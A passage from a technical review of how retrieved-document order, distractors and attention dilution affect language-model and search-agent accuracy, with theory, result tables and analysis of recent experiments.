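*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) reused the original passages for 800 questions, with ten passages per question. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, were 4.1 to 7.6 points more accurate when the gold document was at the start than when it was in the middle. In an older, smaller model, a different prompt template reduced the advantage of putting the gold document at the start from 7.0 points to 0.5 on a subset of 200 questions. Position curves therefore depend on the prompt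 as well as the model, which makes it risky to compare curves from different papers.

Some newer models still have severe trouble with material in the middle of their input on other tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models on maths problems placed within about 8,000 tokens of filler. With the problem in the middle, Kimi K2.5 scored 40%, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and a Qwen model 4%. The models could solve the problems when a second copy was added at the end, so the difficulty of the maths doesn't explain the failures.

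The effect of position also varies with context length and task. *HELMET* (2024) tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly favoured the end, and often favoured the middle over the start. *MGAL* (2026) asked models for a missing sentence, and most did best when the sentence belonged in the middle of the document.

### Does position matter with real search results?

In all these tests, the experimenter chooses the distractors and moves one gold document among them. Real search results may contain several relevant passages or none, and the most misleading passages tend to rank near the top. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) argue that these conditions nearly cancel the effect of position.

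They first repeated the controlled test with five passages, using the previous section's score for how distracting a passage is. When Qwen 2.5 7B read one relevant passage among weak distractors, its accuracy was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. They then varied the position of a hard distractor instead, which misled the model more at the beginning or end of the list (36–44%) than in the middle (28–34%). Passages at the beginning or end therefore have more influence on the answer, whether they help or mislead.

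Next they gave four models the top five passages from a real search and compared five ways of ordering them. Three were simple: the search engine's ranking, the reverse ranking and a random shuffle. The other two used the position curves from the controlled tests. One put the highest-ranked passages in the slots where a relevant passage had helped most, and the other put them in the slots where a hard distractor had done least harm. Accuracy in percent, using an embedding retriever with a reranker, was as follows:

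| Model | Ranked | Reversed | Shuffled | Most helpful slots | Least harmful slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No ordering strategy differed significantly from random shuffling. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to hard distractors ranked alongside relevant passages. With embedding retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the first ten results, so moving top results into favoured positions promotes distractors as well as relevant passages.

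This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler one. Even in the controlled test, Qwen scored less than 4 points higher with the best slot than with the worst, so a clever ordering could not have helped much. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the orders are equally good. The search engine's own ranking came last or tied for last with all four models, and with Qwen it scored 2.5 points below a random shuffle. The paper makes a good case against elaborate reordering, but the usual ranked order may not be the best default.

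### Small averages, many changed answers

*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much more worrying results. It also used five retrieved documents, fixing the gold document in one position and rearranging the other four. Over 1,000 questions, the rate at which rearranging produced a wrong answer from Llama 3 8B was 50.8% with the gold document first and 84.4% with it last.

The paper defines this rate loosely, but it seems more likely to be the share of questions for which at least one order gave a wrong answer than an ordinary error rate. The same model answered 45.8% of the full question set correctly, even though that set includes questions for which the search found no gold document. Four documents also have 24 possible orders, so the model had many chances to fail on each question.

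On that reading, Zhang and colleagues and Cuconasu and colleagues can both be right, because they measured different things. Here is an invented example with ten questions and the same documents in two orders:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| Order B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 6 |

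Switching from A to B lowers accuracy by only 10 points, but half the questions change between right and wrong. Questions 5, 6 and 7 go from right to wrong, and 8 and 9 go from wrong to right. If $L$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and $G$ is the share that go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $G - L$, here −10 points, while the share of questions that change is $G + L$, here 50%. Accuracy stays the same whenever $G = L$, no matter how many questions change.

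*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six models on 920 yes/no health questions, each with one document supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. Qwen3.5-9B scored 83.6% with the correct document first and 81.5% with it second, a difference of 2.1 points. But swapping the documents changed at least 11.4% of each model's answers. Since a changed yes/no answer goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, moving the correct document from first to second must have turned at least 6.7% of Qwen's answers from right to wrong and at least 4.6% from wrong to right.

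The average effect was sometimes large. Accuracy for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, fell from 84.7% to 65.3% when the correct document came second instead of first. All six models did better with the correct document first, but Carletti and colleagues generally found the opposite with conflicting text and numbers, so there seems to be no safe rule about where to put the best evidence.

The two measures also diverge in multiple-choice tests. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), asking a Llama model to reason before answering reduced a measure of how much its accuracy varied across answer positions from 5.56 to 0.81. But reordering the options still changed its answer on 53.3% of questions, down from 54.7%. The nearly flat curves that Li and colleagues found for reasoning models are also averages, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

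### Training a model to be consistent

In the invented example, the model gets four questions right in both orders and nine right in at least one. No single ordering rule can get all nine right, because different questions need different orders. Training the model might get all nine right, since it can already produce the correct answers.

Stable-RAG does this by turning the model's disagreements with itself into training examples. It presents each question with its five documents in all 120 orders and records the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before the answer begins. A clustering algorithm groups similar states, and the model writes out one answer per group instead of 120. Zhang and colleagues then build pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer:

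- If the model is right in some orders and wrong in others, they prefer its most frequent right answer to its most frequent wrong one.
- If it is always wrong and the documents don't contain the answer, they prefer "I don't know" to the wrong answer.
- If it is always wrong although the documents do contain the answer, they prefer the correct answer to "I don't know".

The training data excludes questions that the model always gets right. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, then makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

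Stable-RAG raised accuracy, averaged over three datasets and two retrievers, from 45.7% to 52.3% for Llama 3 8B and from 48.1% to 50.3% for Qwen3-8B. Only part of this gain comes from handling order better. With Llama, Stable-RAG beat ordinary DPO, which doesn't use the different orders, by 1.1 to 4.0 points in five of six tests and trailed it by about 1 point in the other. Training cut the failure rate from 50.8% to 28.3% when the gold document came first, but only from 84.4% to 73.0% when it came last, so the trained model still depends heavily on document order.

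A simpler method is to fine-tune the model on several copies of each question, with the documents shuffled differently in each. Chu and colleagues tried this with eight copies and measured a consistency rate, the share of the eight orders that produce the model's most common answer. For Llama 3.2 3B on SearchQA, a set of questions answered from documents, the rate rose from 81.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 86.5%. Accuracy fell from 58.7% to 56.3%, which is possible because repeating the same wrong answer across orders also raises the consistency rate.

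Their alternative, Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question in eight random orders and earns a reward $R$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\bar{R}_j$ be the average reward for question $j$ over its eight orders and $b$ the average over all questions in the training batch. The training signal for answer $i$ to question $j$ is

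$$A_{ji} = \alpha(\bar{R}_j - b) + (1 - \alpha)(R_{ji} - \bar{R}_j)$$

which the software then rescales. Chu and colleagues intend the first term to reward questions that the model gets right in every order, and the second to reward individual correct answers.

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, however, and at that value $\bar{R}_j$ cancels out:

$$A_{ji} = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_{ji} - b)$$

A correct answer then gets the same signal whether the model was right in one order or in all eight. DGAO still differs from GRPO, a common method that compares answers only with other answers to the same question. A question the model gets right every time contributes nothing under GRPO, because no answer beats the average. DGAO still counts it as a success, which may help the model keep its stable correct answers.

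On two sets of document questions and three small models, DGAO raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and consistency by 0.2 to 3.5 points. Some of the consistency gain follows from the accuracy gain, because correct answers agree with each other. DGAO also trained on eight document orders per question, while ordinary fine-tuning used one.

Shuffling the training documents doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues used each training question once, with the gold document in a random slot among 19 shuffled distractors, and trained the model to give the answer it had given when it read the gold document alone. For Vicuna-7B, an older model, average accuracy over five positions of the gold document rose from 56.6% to 65.3%, and accuracy at the worst position rose from 51.3% to 58.4%. When they left the distractors in search order and trained on the correct answers,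 accuracy also rose with the gold document in the middle, but fell from 62.8% to 53.3% when it came first. Their equation predicts this loss, since a model trained with the most convincing distractors always at the top learns to give less weight to documents there.

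## Theories of interference and position bias

Distractors, length and order can all change a model's answer, and researchers have proposed several theories of why. Most of them start from attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of its context. (The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.)

### How attention works

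A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Within a layer, only attention moves information between tokens. To update a token, an attention head, one of many small units that work in parallel, gives a score $s_i$ to that token and to every earlier one. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

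The weights add up to one, and the head outputs an average of the tokens' information, weighted by $\alpha_i$. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every token added to the context reduces the weights of the others.

### Dilution

Suppose one token holds the answer and scores $m$ points above $N$ competitors, which all have the same score. Its weight is then

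$$\alpha = \frac{e^m}{e^m + N}$$

With $m = 5$, the weight is about 0.60 for 100 competitors and 0.13 for 1,000. For 84,000, about as many tokens as 33 searches can add, it is below 0.002. To keep the weight at 0.60 as the competitors increase from 100 to 1,000, the lead must rise from 5 points to 7.3, because $m$ has to grow by as much as $\log N$. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives a similar formula for attention that finds a token by its distance, and the formula fits the weights in trained networks well ($R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.94).

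In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that if the gap between the highest and lowest scores has a fixed limit, every token's weight shrinks towards zero as the context grows. They also proved that a transformer with a finite vocabulary always has such a limit, though it could be too high to matter in practice. They measured average gaps of 5.7 and 5.8 points in two of Google's Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code, so a lead of 5 is realistic.

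A head with a gap of 5.7 points can't give any one of 4,000 tokens a weight above about 0.07. The widest gap in the smaller Gemma model was 14.8 points, which in principle is enough to give one token out of a million most of the weight. Dilution must therefore affect some heads far more than others.

The formula also describes only one head in one layer. A real model has hundreds of heads, and perhaps only a few of them need to find the answer. Early layers can filter out a passage by changing its vectors so that later layers score it lower, and training can widen the answer's lead in score. So we can't predict from the formula alone how much accuracy a model will lose.

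In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution and accuracy together. They trained a small model to read a collection of documents and output the code of the document that best answers a query. The model was right for 95.8% of queries with 500 documents but only 0.2% with 10,000. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%.

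In the layer where the small model selected its answer, the gold document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, so the layer was passing on information from distractors instead. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the gold document first for 33% of queries, but the model returned it for only 18.8%.

Gollapudi and colleagues then multiplied the scores by a factor that grows with $\log N$, which raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Letting only the 256 highest-scoring documents into the later layers raised it to 18.8%. These gains are good evidence that dilution caused part of the collapse, but it can't have caused all of it. An embedding retriever scores each document separately and so has no dilution, yet it also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, because the larger collections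 contained more documents that looked like the right one.

Another possible remedy is to replace softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, with such a function, the lead in score a token needs does not depend on context length, provided the number of high-scoring tokens stays fixed.

### Why the strongest distractor matters most

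The dilution formula gives all competitors the same score, but some search results look much more like the answer than others. Because softmax uses exponentials, a single strong distractor can greatly reduce the target's weight. In the example with 100 competitors, raising one of them to the target's score cuts the target's weight from 0.60 to 0.37, although the competitors' average score rises by only 0.05. It would take nearly 150 more ordinary competitors to reduce the weight as much.

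Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. It makes three main assumptions:

- The context contains one piece of evidence, with a score of at most $\gamma$.
- The $N$ distractors have independent scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
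- If the evidence has a weight below some threshold $\rho$, the model answers correctly with probability at most $a_0$.

The expected accuracy $A_N$ then satisfies

$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\left[\Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N, \qquad b = \gamma + \tau \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\tau$ is a constant that divides the scores before softmax. The proof uses the fact that a single distractor scoring above $b$ pushes the evidence's weight below $\rho$. Each distractor stays below $b$ with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)$, so all $N$ stay below $b$ with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$.

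For example, suppose $\rho = 1/2$, so that $b = \gamma$, and $a_0 = 0$. If the evidence scores three standard deviations above the average distractor, each distractor has only a 0.13% chance of beating it, but accuracy can be at most 87% with 100 distractors and 26% with 1,000. The limit falls because the best of 1,000 distractors is likely to be stronger than the best of 100, even though the average distractor is equally weak in both cases.

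To keep accuracy high, the evidence's score must grow at least as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$, which rises slowly, from about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors to 5.3 for a million. The true requirement is higher because the proof covers only the damage from a single strong distractor. It ignores dilution, which requires the evidence's lead to grow with $\log N$.

Ghaffari and colleagues interpret $N$ as the number of distractors that could plausibly score as high as the evidence, not as the length of the context. A thousand irrelevant sentences might therefore add almost nothing to $N$.

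### Tests of the theorem

Ghaffari and colleagues tested the prediction on OpenAI's GPT-4o by hiding one fact and several decoys among sentences from a novel. The decoys used the same phrasing as the fact but stated different values. Accuracy was 100% with 100 surrounding sentences and 80% with 300, 500 and 1,000. Each condition had only 10 trials, so 80% means two errors. Even if length made no difference, all six errors would fall in the 30 longer trials about 15% of the time.

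The flat line from 300 to 1,000 also fits the theorem poorly, because the theorem predicts a continuing decline towards $a_0$. Ghaffari and colleagues could fit their equation to the data only by setting $a_0$ to about 78%. But $a_0$ is supposed to be the accuracy of a model that can't use the evidence, and a model guessing among several values would score much lower than 78%. A simpler explanation is that sentences from a novel hardly compete with the hidden fact, so adding more of them doesn't increase the effective $N$.

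A test on the small model Gemma 3 4B varied the number of near-identical decoys among 50 distractors. Over 15 trials per condition, accuracy was 100% with no decoys, 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five. However, the decoys differed from the true sentence only in the number they gave, so nothing in the wording marked the right one. Picking at random would give 50%, 33% and 17% with one, two and five decoys, close to the model's accuracy. The result may therefore reflect an ambiguous question more than a failure of attention.

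The paper's most useful test removed competing documents instead of adding them. GPT-4.1 answered 100 questions that each required two documents, first with all the documents in the context and then with only the 16 that a keyword search ranked highest. With the full context, accuracy stayed near 65% up to 32,000 tokens and fell to 57% at 512,000. On questions where the search kept both required documents, accuracy at 512,000 tokens was 71% with the shortened context and 60% with the full one.

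However, the search lost at least one necessary document for 21% of the questions, so the overall gain was only 2 percentage points. Keeping 192 documents instead of 16 increased the gain to 7 points, a borderline result with 100 questions ($p = 0.09$). Removing distractors seems to help a model use its evidence, as the theorem implies, but dilution would predict the same benefit.

Ghaffari and colleagues also checked the assumption about scores and found that attention scores in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B did not follow a normal distribution. Llama's highest distractor score was still within 7% of the theorem's $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ for 20, 50 and 100 distractors, but Gemma's was about 50% above it with 50 distractors. Gemma's top score also did not always rise as its context grew, so the theorem is at best a rough guide to real scores.

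### How the architecture favours some positions

Dilution and strong distractors can explain why extra text does harm, but not why accuracy follows a U-shaped curve by position. One possible explanation for the curve is the causal mask, which lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Early tokens influence the last one directly and through every token in between.

For example, suppose there are three tokens, and each gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. After one layer, the last token draws a third of its information from each. In the second layer it again averages all three vectors, but the vectors for tokens 2 and 3 now contain information from token 1, so token 1's share of the last token rises to 0.61.

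Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. These help the last token keep its own information. The third row of the table assumes that each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes half from attention:

| Share of the last token's information | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
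| Two layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The third row is already U-shaped. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that with attention only, the first token's share approaches 1 as layers are added. Trained models don't behave this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, showed that including residual connections removes most of the mismatch.

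Researchers measured how strongly each layer mixes in new information in ten trained models. They used these measurements to predict each position's influence on the next token, then compared the predictions with measured influence. Predictions based on attention alone were off by an average of 62% of the context's length, compared with 9% for predictions that used the measured mixing. When the researchers strengthened or weakened attention in six models, the theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

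Herasimchyk and colleagues took the mixing from trained models, so training may have shaped it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found a U-shaped pattern of influence even in networks with random weights, and the pattern remained after training. But in Chowdhury's formula, influence falls steadily across the prompt and rises only at the last token. That token usually belongs to the question or the formatting, so the formula can't explain why models often do well when the last *document* holds the answer.

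Position encodings, which tell the model where each token is, are a better explanation for that. A method called ALiBi lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, and the more common RoPE rotates the vectors in a way that tends to weaken distant tokens more gently. Wu and colleagues calculated how this competes with the causal mask. If attention weakens by a factor of $e^{-m}$ per token, influence after $t$ layers peaks at a distance of about

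$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

With 32 layers and $m = 0.1$, the peak is about 300 tokens back. More layers move it towards the start of the context, and a stronger decay moves it towards the end. Adding layers did increase the preference for early items in small networks that Wu and colleagues trained with answers at random positions. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports nearly the reverse in trained language models, with later layers favouring recent words more and early words less. The two findings may be compatible, since influence can build up over many layers even if each later layer favours recent words.

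Huan and Yuan (2026) conclude in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that neither the causal mask nor residual connections alone force a U-shaped position bias. The architecture makes this bias likely, but the trained weights also matter.

### How training contributes

The small networks that Wu and colleagues trained developed a U-shaped accuracy curve only when the answers in the training data were always at the start or end. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) produced a U-shaped curve with training tasks that did not favour the start. They trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to begin with its first items, and models that had to recall only the last few items did best on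 the most recent. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks had the U-shaped curve.

The preference for early items seems to depend on both the causal mask and the task. T5, which reads its input without a causal mask, did not show this preference when Salvatore and colleagues trained it to recall whole lists. In the other models, the preference disappeared when the researchers disrupted attention sinks, the first few tokens, which receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

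Training can also weaken the bias. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B during further training on long texts, and the model became much better at predicting answers hidden in the middle. Reasoning seems to help too, judging by the flatter curves that Li and colleagues found for DeepSeek models. When a model reasons, it may restate the evidence and so put a copy near the end of the context, though its causal mask and position encodings stay the same.

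So the best-tested predictions are about influence inside the network, not whether the answers are correct. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval accuracy for future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that influence measures accuracy. A token with little influence on average can still determine the answer when it is relevant.

### When the agent chooses its own distractors

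All these theories take the context as given. In the theorem by Ghaffari and colleagues, for instance, the distractors' scores are independent, but the pages about Uttarakhand in the Idaho example all came from the same wrong guess.

This could make the theorem's predictions too pessimistic or too optimistic. Ten pages that repeat the same claim are less likely to include a very strong distractor than ten unrelated pages are. But if each misleading page leads to a query that finds a more convincing one, the distractors get stronger as the search continues. The theorem also assumes that the evidence is in the context from the start, so it doesn't cover runs in which the agent never finds it.

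A theory of active search would have to include the probability of each query given everything the agent has read so far. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) offers a starting point. It uses logs of more than 14 million search requests to calculate how many of the new words in each query had appeared in earlier results. A match doesn't prove that the agent took the word from those results, because it might have used the same word anyway. To find out, an experimenter would have to change an early result and see whether the later queries change too.

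## Order, failed work and first guesses during active search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether early material steers an agent's search. They changed only that material, using ten models from five companies and 1,000 small fictional worlds. In separate experiments, they swapped the first two search results, put a record of failed work into the context before the agent started, and added a wrong guess to the user's question.

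### The fictional worlds

A program builds each world from templates, so the answer each document supports is known. Each world contains 19 to 29 documents about invented people and events, so a model can't answer from memory. The agent can run a keyword search, which returns up to three titles with nine-word snippets, or open a document in full. Both actions count towards a fixed budget of 3 calls in the order experiment, 12 in the failed-work experiment and 8 in the first-guess experiment. When the budget runs out, the agent must answer.

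The documents are typically only 17 or 18 words long, and a snippet often reveals what the document says. The experiments can therefore show how an agent reacts to a particular piece of evidence, but not how it handles a context full of long pages.

Each agent faces the same world under two conditions, $h_1$ and $h_0$, that differ in one respect. Let $Z_w$ be 1 if some outcome occurs in world $w$, such as a wrong answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect is the average difference over the $n$ worlds with usable results in both conditions, usually 200:

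$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\left[Z_w(h_1) - Z_w(h_0)\right]$$

If an agent gives the wrong answer in 100 of 200 worlds under one condition and in 40 of the same 200 under the other, $\Delta$ is 30 percentage points. Because both conditions use the same worlds, the difficulty of the worlds can't produce the difference. Xiao and Yu count an effect as detected if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero and it passes a significance test adjusted for the number of models.

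### Swapping the first two results

One question in the order experiment is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three of the world's 20 documents name Ines Ashdown, which is the right answer. Two name Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The first page of results always has the same three documents: a symposium bulletin naming Morrow, some recollections naming Ashdown, and an irrelevant entry. The bulletin comes first in one condition and the recollections come first in the other.

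In a run with the bulletin first, Claude Haiku 4.5 used its three calls to search, open the bulletin and open the recollections. It answered that the sources conflict and named both people, which the grader recorded as no choice. That answer seems sensible, since Ashdown is right only because more documents in the collection name her, and an agent that uses its calls this way never sees that majority. If anything, an event's own bulletin sounds more reliable than someone's recollections of it.

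The table gives the increase in wrong answers, in percentage points, when the document supporting the wrong candidate came first. The middle column comes from a fixed-document test that used the full text of all five relevant documents.

| Model | Agent searches | All evidence supplied | Searching runs with no choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67 |
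| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21 |

During active search, document order had a detectable effect on every model except Fable 5, which returned so many empty responses that its true effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 points. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest effect, giving the wrong answer in about 69% of runs when the wrong document came first and about 3% when it came second. When the models received all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next had a detectable effect.

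The refusals make some of these effects look smaller than they are. GLM-5 made no choice in 91% of runs with the wrong document first, so the measured effect of order could not have been much larger than 7.6 points. When it did choose, it almost always picked the candidate supported by the first document. With the wrong document first, it made a choice in only 17 runs and picked the wrong candidate in at least 15 of them. With the right document first, it made a choice in 27 runs and picked the wrong candidate in at most two.

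### Is searching the cause?

Xiao and Yu suggest that answers are more sensitive to the order of early evidence when the agent searches than when it receives everything at once. But they acknowledge that the two tests differ in other ways. A model given all five documents sees three that support the right candidate and two that support the wrong one, while a searching agent that opens both relevant documents on the first page sees one for each. Order can more easily decide the answer when the documents are evenly split than when most of them support one candidate.

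The scoring also misses some possible order effects when the model receives all the evidence. GLM-5 answered correctly in 60 of 200 runs when a wrong document came first and in 73 of 200 when a right one did. It made no choice in the other runs, and because it never gave the wrong answer, its measured order effect is zero. Luna's correct answers rose from 125 to 141 when a right document came first. These gains of 6.5 and 8 percentage points could be due to chance, but GLM-5's gain is almost as large as its order effect during active search.

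A fairer comparison would give the model only the two conflicting documents from the first page. Han and colleagues' health questions had this form, and document order strongly affected one of their models, so a large order effect can occur without any searching.

Records of which documents each agent opened help separate the explanations. When the wrong document came first, GPT-5.6 Sol opened a document supporting the right candidate in 193 of 200 runs, but chose the wrong candidate in 69% of them. MiniMax did the same in 66% of 181 runs. The agents had found the evidence in these runs, so their errors look much like the order effects in fixed-document tests.

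Opus 5, by contrast, opened a document supporting the right candidate in only 58 of 200 runs, and it never chose the wrong candidate in those. In the other 142 runs, it chose the wrong candidate 43% of the time. This kind of error does depend on active search, because a model that receives every document can't stop after the first. But Opus 5 decided when to read further, so the comparison doesn't prove that opening the second document would have corrected the errors in the other runs.

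The tight budget seems to contribute to Opus 5's errors. Its order effect was 7 points in an early version of the experiment, where an agent could exceed the three-call limit by requesting several calls at once. When Xiao and Yu enforced the limit on every call, the effect rose to 36 points, while no other model's effect changed by more than 8 points. In the final version, which also put the same documents on the first page in both conditions, Opus 5's effect was 26 points. The effect sizes in the table therefore depend a good deal on the software around the model.

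Agents in simulated shopping can also stop at the first acceptable option. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a test environment where agents buy services for customers, a business's position in the search results had a modest effect on agents' choices, and the order in which proposals arrived had a much larger one. The agents took the first proposal in at least 60% of cases, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some conditions. A simple warning may not prevent such effects. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) told shopping agents to ignore a product's position on the page, but position still affected their choices.

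### What changes after the first result

Another way to separate the effect of order from the effect of searching is to freeze a finished search and change only the order of two results. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded a GPT-5.4 agent answering everyday questions with live web search. They found 113 pairs of documents in which both came from the same search and supported the same fact. They swapped the two documents in each pair within the recorded context and had the model write a new answer without searching again.

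The model cited a document 7.9 percentage points more often when the document was ranked above its partner, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In another 56 pairs, the difference was zero. In the original searches, the model had cited 85.1% of first-ranked documents and 42.8% of fifth-ranked ones. Most of this gap probably arises because search engines put better pages first, so estimates based only on recorded searches can greatly exaggerate the effect of rank.

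The paired documents agree, so swapping them tests which source the model credits, not which answer it gives. The small effect is still consistent with order mattering less once the search is over.

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the order of retrieved documents and then let the search continue. They used Open Deep Research, a public research agent, with 36 debatable claims and a fixed set of documents for and against each. The search tool favoured supporting documents in one run of each pair and opposing documents in the other. Both runs started from the same state with the same first query. The software reused the model's earlier output whenever an input was repeated, so the runs could diverge only after the agent had read different documents.

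By the fourth round, 63.9% of the pairs had issued different queries. This is direct evidence that early documents change what an agent searches for next. On a scale from −1 (all opposing) to +1 (all supporting), the average score of the first two documents read differed by 0.58 between the conditions. Some of that gap is built into the experiment, because the search tool drew documents at random with odds that favoured one side. Xiao and colleagues scored the documents the agent read but not the position its final report took, so the effect on the report is unknown.

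### Failed work in the history

An agent on a long search accumulates both evidence and failed attempts. People sometimes stick with a failing plan because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. Xiao and Yu tested for a similar effect using questions that require a chain of documents.

One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. According to a record of the event, the curator came from a certain delegation. A second document identifies Dagny Hollman as the delegation's leader, and two more link her to Cobalt Laboratories, the answer. Another chain leads from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to a company called Meridian Analytics, but it is unrelated to the answer.

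Before the agent started, Xiao and Yu put up to ten searches along the second chain in its context, formatted like its own tool calls. The agent then had 12 calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted it as having switched strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

Ten failed searches also make the context longer, so Xiao and Yu needed a control for length. They wrote a neutral history of ten searches for unrelated people and organisations in the same world, with the same number of results and nearly the same amount of text. Let $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_D$ be the share of runs that switch with no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history. The total drop then splits into two parts:

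$$p_0 - p_D = \underbrace{(p_0 - p_N)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(p_N - p_D)}_{\text{dead-end content}}$$

Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Of the 76.5-point drop, 13 points come from having a history of that length and 63.5 from what the history contained. Much of the drop appeared with just two failed searches.

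Dead-end content had a much smaller effect on the other eight models. It lowered switching by 17.4 points in GLM-5, 15.0 in Opus 5 and between 3.6 and 8.0 in five others. MiniMax, the model most affected by the order of results, switched in every run. The neutral history had no effect on any of the eight. Xiao and Yu could not run this test on Fable 5, because its safety layer blocks invented tool histories.

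The prompt's wording may explain part of the effect. After the dead-end history, a message tells the agent to continue its investigation from where it left off. A model that follows this literally will keep looking into the organising committee. The dead end also looks relevant to the question, unlike the neutral searches, so an agent might reasonably try it again.

If this were a human-like sunk-cost effect, it should also matter whose work had failed. Xiao and Yu tested this separately by summarising the same dead-end steps in text and describing them either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any of the ten models, and in eight they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the work was someone else's, which is the opposite of what a sunk-cost effect predicts, but this could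 be chance. The agents seem to respond to the content of the history rather than to whether the work was their own.

All these histories were invented, whereas an agent normally produces its own failed searches. In an exploratory test, Xiao and Yu rigged the results of the first five searches so that the agent's own work led to the dead end. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs continued to a sixth search, and 24 of those (96%) switched, compared with 23.5% after ten invented steps. But those 25 runs are not a random sample, and the main problem in the other 175 was that the agent stopped too soon.

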